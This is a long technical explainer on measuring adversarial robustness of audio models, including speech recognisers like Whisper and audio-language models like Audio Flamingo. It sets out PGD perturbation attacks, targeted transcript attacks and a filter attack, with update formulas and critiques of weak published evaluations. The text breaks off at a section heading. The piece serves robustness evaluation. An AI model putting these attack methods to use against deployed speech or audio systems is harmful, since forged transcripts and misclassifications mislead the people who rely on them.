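# Measuring the adversarial robustness of audio models: attack budgets, step counts and area-under-curve summaries

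## How attacked accuracy is measured: attacks, budgets and scores

Audio models turn recordings into outputs such as a transcript, a speaker's name or a label like "siren". Adversarial robustness is how well such a model keeps working when someone has altered the recording to make it fail. The usual alteration is an adversarial perturbation, a small signal computed to make the model err and added to the recording. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, picked ten wrong sentences for each of 100 speech recordings. For all 1,000 pairs, they found a faint signal that made the DeepSpeech recogniser transcribe the recording as the chosen sentence.

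Researchers measure a model's robustness by attacking it and checking how accurate it remains. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified recordings that the model gets right. Attacked accuracy, which many papers call robust accuracy, is the share it gets right after an attack has altered the recordings within a stated limit. Attacked accuracy depends as much on the evaluator as on the model, because the evaluator decides how large a perturbation to allow and how hard to search for one that causes an error.

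### One recording, one classifier

A five-second recording of a dog barking, sampled 16,000 times a second, is a list x of 80,000 numbers between −1 and 1. A classifier C chooses among 50 labels and correctly labels the recording "dog". An attacker then adds a second list of 80,000 numbers, the perturbation δ, so that the classifier receives x + δ. Whether it still answers "dog" depends on what the attacker knows, what the attacker wants, and which δ are allowed, so the evaluator has to settle these first.

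Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this set of assumptions a threat model. They advise assuming the worst about the attacker's knowledge, namely that the attacker has the model's weights, can compute gradients through it, and knows how any defence works. This is the white-box setting. Attackers who know less are also realistic. Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, computed perturbations using only public copies of CLAP, a family of models that place sounds and text in a shared space. They then tried them on other audio systems they had never queried.

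The attacker's goal also matters. An untargeted attack on the dog recording succeeds if the classifier gives any label other than "dog". A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the label the attacker chose, such as "gunshot". People disagree about whether untargeted attacks on speech recognisers are worth studying. Carlini and Wagner thought they mostly weren't, because making a recogniser write "sentense" for "sentence" does an attacker little good. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, treat an untargeted attack as a denial of service that ruins the whole transcript, which seems like something an attacker might want.

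The budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation the attack may use. The perturbation's size is measured with a norm, a rule for turning its 80,000 numbers into one. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single sample, so an L∞ budget of 0.001 lets the attacker change every sample by up to 0.001. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 budget limits their combined size. The attacker may spread small changes over the whole recording or concentrate them in a single loud click.

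### Searching for the perturbation

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer y. Accuracy itself is no use for this, because it stays flat until the label flips. Write f for the model's numerical outputs and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, meaning the list of slopes that shows how the loss responds to a nudge in each sample:

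$$g_k = \nabla_\delta\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta_k),\, y\big)$$

For an L∞ budget the update is

$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)\big)$$

and for an L2 budget it is

$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(\delta_k + \alpha\,\frac{g_k}{\|g_k\|_2}\right)$$

Here δₖ is the perturbation after k updates, α is the step size, and Π is the projection that brings the result back inside the budget. The attack repeats the update K times, where K is the step count. Evaluators usually make α proportional to ε. For a targeted attack, y becomes the attacker's chosen output and the plus sign becomes a minus, so that the update lowers the loss.

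The L∞ and L2 updates differ because their budgets limit δ in different ways. Suppose the loss is roughly linear near the current δ. Under L∞, each sample has its own limit, so the best step moves every sample by the full α in whichever direction raises the loss, and only the sign of each sample's slope matters. Under L2, a single limit covers all the samples together, so the best step moves each sample in proportion to its slope.

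Under L∞, projection clips each sample's change to the range from −ε to ε. If ε is 0.001 and a step takes one sample's change to 0.001015, projection sets it to 0.001. Under L2, if the norm of the whole perturbation δ exceeds ε, projection multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂. Most attacks then also clip x + δ to the valid range of the waveform. This can only move a sample closer to its original value, so the perturbation stays within the budget.

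*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) runs an L∞ attack on two speech recognisers, taking 100 steps of size ε/40. It starts each search by changing each sample by an amount drawn uniformly at random between −ε and ε. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues, 2026) uses the L2 update for 300 steps, then scales the final perturbation up to the full budget.

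The attack starts at a random point because the slopes at the original recording can be misleading, and some defences flatten them there, intentionally or not. Carlini and colleagues report that random starts can cut the distortion an attack needs by about 10%, and that ten or more starting points work well. With some losses, the search cannot move at all from a start at δ = 0. For example, one of the two losses that Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues used is the squared distance between the model's internal representations of the clean and the perturbed recording. That distance is at its minimum at δ = 0, so every slope there is zero.

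### Why the result is only an upper bound

What the evaluator would like to know is the worst-case accuracy: the share of recordings that the model gets right under every perturbation within the budget. For N recordings with right answers yᵢ,

$$A^{*}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{C(x_i+\delta)=y_i\}$$

where the term in braces counts 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nobody can try every δ. Even if each of the 80,000 samples could only go up by ε or down by ε, there would be 2 to the power 80,000 combinations. PGD tries a few hundred points along one path.

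If the attack finds an error on a recording, a harmful perturbation exists. If it finds none, the recording counts as correct, even though the attack may have missed a harmful perturbation. Attacked accuracy is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. Conversely, the measured error rate is a lower bound on the worst-case error rate.

PGD can cause far more errors than random noise with the same budget. Prescott and colleagues compared the two on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. At an L∞ budget of 0.001, Whisper got about 5% of words wrong with noise, the same as on clean audio, and 38% wrong with PGD. At a budget of 0.02, the error rates were 6% with noise and 96% with PGD. Noise and PGD lowered a standard measure of speech quality by about the same amount, so worse audio quality alone does not explain the difference. Testing only with noise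 would have made Whisper look nearly immune.

Noise is a feeble attack, and nobody serious would stop there. But two respectable versions of PGD can disagree badly too. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues attacked WavLM, a speech model, with the same budget and the same 300 steps under two different losses. The loss that matches the model's actual task, transcription, raised the word error rate by 20 percentage points. The loss that only scrambles the internal representations raised it by 47. Going by the task loss alone, WavLM would look more than twice as sturdy as it is. (For a second model, wav2vec 2.0, their tables contradict each other about which loss did more damage, perhaps because two columns changed places, so WavLM is the safer illustration.)

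Evaluators can tighten the upper bound by running several attacks and counting a recording as correct only if the model still answers correctly under every one. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-recording count. They also suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack finds more errors. If it does, the original accuracy was too high. Even with these checks, the result is still an upper bound. A guarantee requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the answer, and such proofs usually need a model designed with them in mind.

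### From ε to decibels

A change of 0.001 per sample may be inaudible under a shout and obvious under a whisper. Audio researchers therefore often state the budget relative to the recording, as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

Higher values mean a quieter perturbation and so a weaker attack. Each additional 20 dB divides the perturbation's norm by ten, so it is a tenth of the recording's norm at 20 dB and a hundredth at 40 dB. The main evaluation of *TransferBreaker* (2026), a defence for speech recognisers, uses attacks at 27 dB, which lets the perturbation's norm reach about 4.5% of the recording's. A wider sweep from 17 to 37 dB covers roughly 14% down to 1.4%.

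For a given recording, an SNR limit is an L2 budget. Rearranging the definition of SNR gives ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖₂ · 10^(−SNR/20), which is how Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues set their budget. Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made the same connection for sound classifiers in *On Adversarial Robustness of Audio Classifiers* and argued that SNR is the more natural measure for audio. SNR also adjusts for length, because the L2 norm of a steady signal grows with the square root of its duration, so the ratio of two such norms stays the same.

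Getting from an L∞ budget to decibels takes one more step. Let T be the number of samples and let rms(x) = ‖x‖₂/√T be the recording's root-mean-square level, a rough measure of its loudness. Suppose the perturbation sits at +ε or −ε on every sample. Its L2 norm is then ε√T, and

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{rms}(x)\sqrt{T}}{\epsilon\sqrt{T}} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{rms}(x)}{\epsilon}$$

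The assumption that every sample reaches the edge of the budget is plausible, because sign steps keep pushing samples towards it. The formula gives the lowest SNR that a budget of ε permits, since any perturbation that leaves some samples short of the edge has less energy and so a higher SNR. Uniform random noise between −ε and ε has an SNR 4.8 dB higher.

Suppose the dog recording has an rms of 0.05. At ε = 0.001, the ratio is 50 and the SNR is about 34 dB. At the same budget, a quieter clip with an rms of 0.01 has a ratio of 10 and an SNR of 20 dB, so the perturbation is five times as large relative to the clip.

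Torp and colleagues attacked clips from two collections of everyday sounds, ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K, at two L∞ budgets and reported the average signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs).

| Dataset | Mean SNR at ε = 0.001 | Mean SNR at ε = 0.0025 | Drop | Drop predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | 38.5 dB | 31.6 dB | 6.9 dB | 8.0 dB |
| UrbanSound8K | 35.2 dB | 28.1 dB | 7.1 dB | 8.0 dB |

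The formula is reasonably accurate. Its error is about 1 dB, which one would expect if fewer samples reach the limit when the limit is larger. Working backwards from the smaller budget gives typical rms levels of about 0.08 for ESC-50 and 0.06 for UrbanSound8K, both ordinary values for such recordings. The 3.3 dB difference between the datasets means that the same ε was nearly one and a half times as large relative to the sound on UrbanSound8K as on ESC-50. A model that did worse on UrbanSound8K might have done so partly because the clips are quieter, which is one reason some evaluators fix the SNR and let ε vary.

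### Check the scale first

The figures so far assume a waveform between −1 and 1. Many programs store the same audio as 16-bit integers from −32,768 to 32,767, which makes ε 32,768 times as large for the same perturbation. *WaveGuard* (2021), a detector for adversarial speech, was tested against one attack with an L∞ bound of 400. Dividing by 32,768 gives an ε of 0.012 on the −1 to 1 scale, about twelve times as large as 0.001. On the dog recording, that bound would allow an SNR as low as 12 dB. An ε of 0.001 applied by mistake to integer audio would be lost in rounding.

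Normalisation causes a subtler problem. Prescott and colleagues scale each recording so that its loudest sample reaches 1 before they attack it. If the quiet clip from earlier, with an rms of 0.01, has its loudest sample at 0.1, scaling multiplies its rms by ten to 0.1. An ε of 0.001 is then 40 dB below the clip's rms instead of 20 dB. The same ε therefore describes attacks of very different strength in this paper and in one that leaves levels unchanged.

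Published budgets vary widely. Prescott and colleagues start at 0.0001, about three steps of 16-bit audio. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) goes up to 0.2. On a waveform between −1 and 1, that would be a fifth of full scale, loud enough to drown out most recordings. Many sound classifiers instead take a spectrogram as input, which shows the energy at each pitch over time. A budget of 0.2 on a spectrogram would not be comparable to 0.2 on a waveform.

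Distortion figures in decibels are not always comparable, because some are ratios of peaks and others are ratios of energies. Carlini and Wagner compared the largest sample of δ with the largest sample of x, and reported an average distortion of −31 dB for their basic attack. On that measure, the unscaled quiet clip at ε = 0.001 has a distortion of −40 dB, while its SNR can be as low as 20 dB. Olivier and Raj later cited Carlini and Wagner's results as SNRs of 30 to 40 dB, which treats a ratio of peaks as a ratio of energies.

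### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. It generally doesn't equal one minus attacked accuracy, because the two can have different denominators. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definitions for classifiers. Attacked accuracy and targeted success divide by all inputs. Untargeted success divides by the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, so that errors the model was already making don't count as successes. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), which studies image classifiers, also measures success only on inputs the model got right.

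Torp and colleagues follow these conventions, and their ESC-50 results for three audio-language models show how much the denominator matters. They attacked each model with perturbations computed on the public CLAP models.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Untargeted success (correctly classified clips) | Targeted success (all clips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 1 | 62.5% | 19.8% | 71.2% | 26.5% |
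| Pengi | 76.3% | 41.5% | 49.8% | 14.3% |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 49.3% | 41.0% | 18.3% | 3.3% |

After the attack, Audio Flamingo 2 is wrong on 59% of clips, but the attack's success rate is 18.3% because most of those errors were there beforehand. For example, suppose the model gets 197 of 400 clips right before the attack, and the attack makes 36 of those answers wrong. That is 18.3% of the 197 correct answers, but only 9% of all 400 clips. A paper could report 59%, 18% or 9% as "the success rate" of the same attack, and the arithmetic would be correct in each case.

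The flips leave 161 clips right. Attacked accuracy of 41% on 400 clips means 164. The missing three are clips that the model had wrong and got right after the attack, by luck. With c for clean accuracy, s for untargeted success and r for the share of all clips repaired in this way,

$$\text{attacked accuracy} = c\,(1-s) + r$$

Strictly, an evaluator should not count the repaired clips as correct. Leaving a recording unchanged (δ = 0) is also within the budget, so a clip that the model gets wrong without an attack is already a worst-case failure. Dropping r lowers Pengi's attacked accuracy from 41.5% to about 38% and barely changes Audio Flamingo 2's.

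The same table shows why clean and attacked accuracy should be reported together. Pengi and Audio Flamingo 2 have almost the same attacked accuracy, about 41%, but Pengi lost half of its correct answers, while Audio Flamingo 2 lost fewer than a fifth and was weak to begin with. Success rate alone can hide low clean accuracy. A classifier that answers "dog" to everything has an untargeted success rate of zero against any attack, yet is right on only 2% of a balanced 50-class test. The 18.3% success rate against Audio Flamingo 2 also doesn't prove that the model is robust. Its audio encoder shares no parameters with the models the attackers had access to, so an attacker with access to Audio Flamingo 2's weights would probably do much better.

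### Scoring transcripts

Speech recognisers need a different score, since a transcript is rarely just right or wrong. Word error rate (WER) compares it with a reference transcript:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N_w}$$

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N_w the number of words in the reference. The number of added words has no limit, so WER can exceed 100%. If the speaker said "stop" and the recogniser wrote "please do not stop now", the WER is 400%. Average WER is sensitive to such high values and to how the evaluator calculates it. For example, one error in a two-word recording and one in an eighteen-word recording give an average of 28% if each recording counts equally, and 10% if all the words are pooled.

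The choice of reference transcript can reverse the meaning of a low WER. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reports a WER of 4.47% on clean recordings and 0.00% on attacked ones. The reference for the attacked recordings was the attacker's sentence, so 0.00% meant that the attack had succeeded completely.

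Turning WER into a success rate requires a threshold for what counts as a successful attack. Carlini and Wagner counted a targeted attack only if the transcript matched the chosen sentence exactly. For untargeted attacks, Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues required a WER of at least 30% that was also at least 20 percentage points higher than on the clean recording. *WaveGuard* counted its untargeted attack as successful when the character error rate, which is computed on letters instead of words, exceeded 50%. Success rates based on different thresholds are not comparable, even at identical attack budgets.

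### The robustness curve

Plotting attacked accuracy, or an error rate, against the attack budget produces a robustness curve, which gives a sense of how a model fails. Testing at a single budget gives only one point on that curve. Prescott and colleagues tested each of their recognisers at enough budgets to trace a curve, using peak-normalised speech and no defence.

| ε (L∞) | Whisper, WER under PGD | wav2vec 2.0, WER under PGD |
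|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| 0.0001 | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.001 | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| 0.005 | 76.8% | 17.4% |
| 0.01 | 82.1% | 23.2% |
| 0.02 | 95.5% | 34.1% |

At a budget of 0.0001, the two models perform similarly. At 0.001 they are 28 points apart, and Whisper's performance has already dropped sharply. wav2vec 2.0's more gradual decline may be partly due to a weaker attack. The two attacks used different losses, each suited to how its model produces text, and the one used on wav2vec 2.0 was the same type of task loss that was weaker on WavLM.

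A curve also helps to catch broken attacks. Every perturbation allowed at 0.001 is still allowed at 0.002, so true worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. If the measured curve rises, the attack has missed some errors, and the evaluator can at least carry over those already found at smaller budgets. Carlini and colleagues add that the curve should extend far enough for accuracy to reach zero. With no limit, an attacker can replace the dog recording with a siren, so if the model still outputs "dog", that is evidence of a bug in the attack.

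Running PGD separately at every budget is slow. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each recording, so one run gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget. Suppose the smallest perturbations it finds for five recordings are 0, 0.0004, 0.0012, 0.003 and 0.008, where 0 means the model already gets the recording wrong. Clean accuracy is 80%. At a budget of 0.001 the model still gets three recordings right, so accuracy is 60%, and at 0.005 it gets one right, so accuracy is 20%. These attacked accuracies are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, because the search may have missed smaller perturbations.

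Dong and colleagues drew such curves for 16 image classifiers, most of which had some defence, and also plotted accuracy against the number of attack steps instead of the budget. The order of the defences could change along either axis. One model might be more accurate than another at a small budget but less accurate at a larger one, or stay accurate for ten steps but lose most of its accuracy by a hundred. When two curves cross, which model ranks higher depends on the budget the evaluator reports or, if they report the area under each curve, on where the range starts and stops.

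## Attacks that fell short: a speech recognition baseline and a filter attack on sound classifiers

A robustness curve can also mislead because the attack used to measure it was too weak. Usually nobody notices until someone else tries a better attack. But in two published evaluations, one of a speech recogniser in 2021 and one of sound classifiers in 2026, the evaluators' own results show that the attack missed stronger perturbations.

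### The Armory baselines

Armory is a software testbed that runs attacks against models and records how much they harm performance. It came out of GARD, a research programme on attacks and defences run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA (2021) described Armory as a way for researchers to test their defences against known attacks and get repeatable results. Its published baselines give researchers a reference point for comparing defences, but they were not presented as worst cases.

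For speech, Armory's *Scenarios* page, in a part last updated in July 2021, pairs the recogniser DeepSpeech 2 with LibriSpeech, a collection of people reading audiobooks aloud. The perturbed audio must have an SNR above 20 dB, to limit how noticeable the perturbation is. By June 2022, Armory had marked DeepSpeech 2 for removal and added a newer recogniser, HuBERT. The 2026 tests of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 by Prescott and colleagues are a better guide to recent systems, but the old results are still useful for the contrast between two of the attacks.

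Both are PGD, run on 100 recordings with no defence. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* gives these word error rates:

| SNR limit | Untargeted PGD | Targeted PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10% | 11% |
| 40 dB | 33% | 88% |
| 30 dB | 46% | 102% |
| 20 dB | 46% | 103% |

Each targeted run used a random target phrase about as long as the real one, but Armory scored both columns against what the speaker said, so they measure the same kind of damage.

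### Why a targeted run counts as an untargeted attack

The budget limits the size of a perturbation, whatever the purpose of the search that found it. A perturbation from a targeted run at 30 dB is therefore also available to an attacker at 30 dB who only wants to ruin the transcript. On recording i, let uᵢ be the WER from the untargeted run, tᵢ the WER from the targeted run and wᵢ the highest WER that any perturbation within the budget could cause. Then wᵢ is at least as large as both uᵢ and tᵢ, and averaging over N recordings gives

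$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(u_i,t_i) \;\ge\; \max(\bar u,\bar t)$$

where the bars mark averages. Pooling all the words instead of averaging over recordings gives the same inequality with different weights. At 30 dB, the worst-case WER is thus at least 102%, and the untargeted run found less than half of that.

The untargeted attack looks even worse when compared across budgets. The targeted attack caused a WER of 88% at 40 dB, while the untargeted attack caused a WER of 46% at 20 dB. The 20 dB limit allows ten times the perturbation norm, so any perturbation that satisfies the 40 dB limit also satisfies the 20 dB limit.

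The inequality assumes the same recordings in both runs, and Armory may have used different samples, since the clean WERs were 10% and 11%. But a one-point difference in clean WER can't plausibly explain gaps of 55 to 57 points under attack. Armory also ran both attacks with a simulated echo path, where the clean WER was 13% in each case. The untargeted attack gave WERs of 38%, 59% and 96% at 40, 30 and 20 dB, and the targeted one gave 75%, 92% and 99%. The gap was only 3 points at 20 dB, but more than 30 points at the other two budgets.

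Aiming at a particular wrong sentence can do more damage than aiming at any wrong sentence, which may be because the two attacks search differently. Carlini and colleagues point out that untargeted attacks usually lower confidence in the right answer, while targeted attacks raise confidence in some other answer. They advise trying both.

For transcripts, the difference could be large. Suppose, as a simplification, that a recogniser assigns a separate probability to each word of a ten-word sentence, and that the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Lowering one word's probability to 10⁻²⁰ adds 46 to the loss but causes only one wrong word. Lowering all ten to 0.1 adds only 23 but could make every word wrong. An attack that only maximises the loss would therefore favour changing the single word. A random target phrase shares few words with the original, so an attack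 that moves towards it has to change nearly every word. This probably explains Armory's results, though the published figures can't confirm it.

The choice of attack also affects whether a defence appears to help or harm. Armory's baseline defence compresses the audio as MP3 before the model transcribes it. Compression raised the WER by 3 to 7 points under the untargeted attack but lowered it by 2 to 4 points under the targeted one. Differences this small on 100 recordings may well be noise, and neither result suggests that MP3 compression is a strong defence.

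### When a falling error rate means a stronger attack

Armory also tested Qin and colleagues' attack, which it calls "Imperceptible ASR". The attack first searches for a perturbation that produces the attacker's sentence, then makes it harder to hear. On 320 recordings, the reported WER was 63% with 100 steps in the first stage, 20% with 200 and 11% with 400. The clean WER was 10%, so a reader might conclude that searching longer made the attack almost harmless.

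That reading is almost certainly wrong. According to Armory's *Measurement Overview*, Armory scores every targeted attack twice, once against the true transcript and once against the attacker's target. In the results, an asterisk marks the targeted PGD runs scored against the true transcript. The Imperceptible ASR runs are also targeted but have no asterisk. If Armory scored them against the attacker's sentence, the figures make sense, because they would mean that after 400 steps the model was producing that sentence with a WER of only 11%. The WER against the real speech would then be near 100%.

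These results can't go on the same robustness curve as the others in any case. The PGD rows list an SNR limit, but the Imperceptible ASR rows list only a step count, so a reader can't tell how large those perturbations were.

An attack can also do damage without causing a high WER against the true transcript. In a later targeted test, Armory changed a few key words to reverse the meaning of a sentence, such as turning "he is a good person" into "he is a bad person". This changes one word in five, a WER of just 20%, so an attack that maximises WER would not aim for it. With 500 PGD steps, 98% of transcripts contradicted the original at 20 dB, 95% did at 30 dB and 53% did at 40 dB, against 5% without an attack.

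### Attacking with a filter

Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, filter the sound instead of adding a signal to it. Their attack makes some frequencies louder and others quieter, roughly as a different microphone or room might. It works on a mel spectrogram, a grid of energies whose frequency bands follow the way people hear pitch.

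Let xᵢⱼ be the energy in band i at time j. The filter has one multiplier hᵢ for each band and keeps it fixed for the whole recording:

$$x'_{ij} = h_i\,x_{ij}, \qquad 1-\epsilon \le h_i \le 1+\epsilon$$

The attack can change each band by up to 10% when ε is 0.1, and can remove a band or double it when ε is 1.

The filter budget also implies a limit in decibels. The change to each value is (hᵢ − 1)xᵢⱼ, which is never larger than ε times the value itself. The L2 norm of the whole change is therefore at most ε‖x‖₂, and

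$$\mathrm{SNR} \ge -20\log_{10}\epsilon$$

This gives 20 dB at ε = 0.1, 6 dB at ε = 0.5 and 0 dB at ε = 1. These SNRs are for the spectrogram, not the waveform, so they aren't directly comparable with Armory's. Because the budget is relative, each ε gives the same SNR for quiet and loud clips.

Dettmer and colleagues attacked two classifiers: PaSST, a transformer that takes 128 frequency bands, and CNN14, a convolutional network that takes 64. They used ESC-50, the collection of everyday sounds from the previous section; SpeechCommands, recordings of 35 spoken words; and NSynth, about 306,000 notes from musical instruments. For each combination of model and dataset, they trained five copies from different random seeds and averaged their accuracy.

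The attacker controls only 64 or 128 numbers, compared with 80,000 for a five-second waveform. Even so, accuracy fell a long way on all three datasets, including at small values of ε. The errors the attack found are real failures of the models, even if the attack is weak. The remaining accuracy is doubtful, because a stronger attack might lower it further.

### How good was the search?

The search is a version of PGD. It starts with every multiplier at 1, which leaves the recording unchanged, and stops when the classifier makes a mistake or the steps run out. If gᵢⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to one spectrogram value, the published update is

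$$h_i \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\Big(h_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{j} g_{ij}\Big)\Big)$$

where clip keeps hᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. This isn't quite the gradient step for a filter. Turning up a band changes its loud moments more than its quiet ones, so the slope with respect to hᵢ weights each moment by its energy:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i} = \sum_j x_{ij}\,g_{ij}$$

The two sums can have opposite signs. Suppose a band has an energy of 10 with a slope of 0.1 at one moment, and an energy of 0.1 with a slope of −1 at the next. The published sum is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so the attack turns the band down, but the weighted sum is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the attack should turn it up. If the code follows the published formula, some of the attack's steps lower the loss instead of raising it.

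Dettmer and colleagues compared their PGD search with random search, which tries random filters within the same budget. PGD was significantly better in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The exception was CNN14 on NSynth, where PGD was not significantly better.

PGD may still have been slightly better than random search on NSynth, even though the difference wasn't significant. The paper used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences lean in one direction. If the pairs were the five trained copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03, when PGD does better on all five. If random search does better on even one, the p-value is at least 2/32, or about 0.06, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The paper also doesn't give the number of PGD steps or random filters, so it is hard to know how fair the comparison was.

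Random search is a stronger baseline for the filter attack than for an attack on a waveform. Gradients help most when there are too many directions to explore by chance, and CNN14's filter has only 64. Failing to beat random search would be a much worse result on a waveform with 80,000 samples.

### Silence as a test

At ε = 1, an attacker can simply set every multiplier to zero. Every spectrogram is then blank, and the classifier must give all the recordings the same label. ESC-50 has 50 equally common classes, so accuracy on these blank inputs is 2%, and the true worst-case accuracy at ε = 1 can't be higher than that.

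Dettmer and colleagues acknowledge that neither PGD nor random search reliably found this filter, and suggest that finding it may be a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem. For random search, if each of PaSST's 128 multipliers is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the chance that all of them land below 0.1 is 0.05 to the power 128, which is less than one in 10¹⁶⁶.

PGD has a different difficulty because it needs the loss to keep rising as the bands get quieter. The training included random changes in volume, which teach a classifier to ignore volume. Turning everything down by half may therefore barely affect the loss, in which case the loss doesn't guide the search toward zero, where the attack would succeed. An evaluator can avoid this problem by testing the blank spectrogram directly, which takes one run of the classifier.

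In the paper's second experiment, Dettmer and colleagues trained PaSST on recordings altered by the filter attack, a method called adversarial training. They trained a separate model for each training budget from 0.1 to 1. These models were much more accurate under the filter attack but slightly less accurate on clean recordings, and training took up to ten times as long on the larger datasets. No training can help a classifier recognise a sound from a blank spectrogram, so on ESC-50, any accuracy above 2% at ε = 1 reflects only how far the attack's search fell short.

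Some of the improvement at smaller budgets is probably real, but it is hard to say how much because the same attack produced both the training and test examples. Carlini and colleagues warn against this, since a model can learn to resist one attack without becoming robust to other perturbations of the same size.

### Checks on an attack

The robustness curve already provides two checks on an attack: its success rate should not fall as the budget grows, and it should always succeed when the budget is unlimited. Carlini and colleagues also expect attacks that use gradients to do better than attacks that don't, such as random search.

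For audio, silence gives the curve a definite endpoint. Adding the perturbation δ = −x to a waveform x cancels it exactly. The perturbation has the same norm as the recording, so the SNR is 0 dB. An L∞ budget allows it once ε reaches the level of the loudest sample. At that point, a classifier's worst-case accuracy can be no higher than the share of recordings in the class it assigns to silence. A speech recogniser that writes nothing for silence has a WER of 100%, because every word is missing. If a measured curve shows much less damage than this at 0 dB, the attack is too weak.

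Random search is stronger than adding noise once, because it keeps the most damaging of many attempts. If a fraction q of the perturbations within the budget cause an error, n independent attempts find at least one with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each random attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of fooling the model, the chance of at least one success is about 1% in a hundred attempts and about 63% in 10,000. Carlini and colleagues suggest running random search with a few hundred thousand attempts on each of about a hundred inputs, starting with large perturbations and allowing only smaller ones after each success. If random search fools the model on a recording where PGD failed, PGD could have done better on that recording, even if it does better than random search on average.

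An attack can pass some of these checks and still be weak. Armory's untargeted PGD never did less damage at a larger budget, although its WER was suspiciously flat between 30 and 20 dB. It also beat Kenansville, a gradient-free attack that removes faint frequencies from speech and reached a WER of only 27% at 20 dB. The comparison with targeted PGD revealed its weakness. The filter attack beat random search in most cases but failed at silence. Carlini and colleagues say that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn against following it mechanically.

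### Repairing a curve that rises

When measured accuracy rises with the budget, the evaluator can fix part of the problem by carrying errors found at small budgets over to all the larger ones. If cᵢ(ε) is 1 when the model withstands the attack on recording i at budget ε, and 0 when it doesn't, the repaired accuracy at the j-th budget is

$$\hat A(\epsilon_j)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{k\le j}\, c_i(\epsilon_k)$$

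Here is an invented example with five recordings and an L∞ budget:

| Recording | ε = 0 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.002 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right |
| B | right | wrong | right | right |
| C | right | right | wrong | right |
| D | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| E | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Measured accuracy | 80% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Lowest average so far | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
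| Repaired accuracy | 80% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

The measured curve rises from 40% to 60%, but worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. An evaluator who has only the averages can carry the 40% forward to the larger budgets. The results for each recording give a more accurate correction. The attack had already fooled the model on B and D at 0.001 and on C at 0.002, so only A still counts as correct at the two largest budgets, and the accuracy there is 20%.

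For speech recognition, the evaluator keeps the highest WER found for each recording at any budget up to the current one. A higher SNR limit means a smaller budget, so results at 40 dB carry over to 30 and 20 dB. The same calculation can include other attacks if their perturbations fit the budget. Results also carry over between filter budgets, because every filter allowed at ε = 0.1 is allowed at ε = 0.2. If a model's output is partly random, the evaluator should run the saved perturbation again, because keeping the highest WER from several random runs would exaggerate the damage.

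The repair can't add errors that no run produced. At 40 dB, the smallest budget in Armory's tests, it could carry over only the errors on clean recordings, where the WER was 10%. The repaired WER for untargeted PGD could therefore be at most 43% at that budget, while the targeted attack reached 88%. It is better to start each new search from the most damaging perturbation found at smaller budgets, so that PGD can improve on it. Evaluators should also publish the unrepaired curve, because a rise in the curve can reveal a faulty attack and the repair removes any rise.

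## Speaker recognition: how many steps and how large

PGD can also miss errors because it stops too soon, or because its steps are too large for it to converge. Some of the most detailed audio evidence on this comes from speaker recognition studies published between 2020 and 2022. Their models are outdated, but the studies varied the number and size of the steps separately, so they are still useful for choosing those settings.

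A speaker recogniser identifies who is talking. In most of the experiments below, it chose from 251 LibriSpeech speakers whose voices it had been trained on.

### Where more steps stopped mattering

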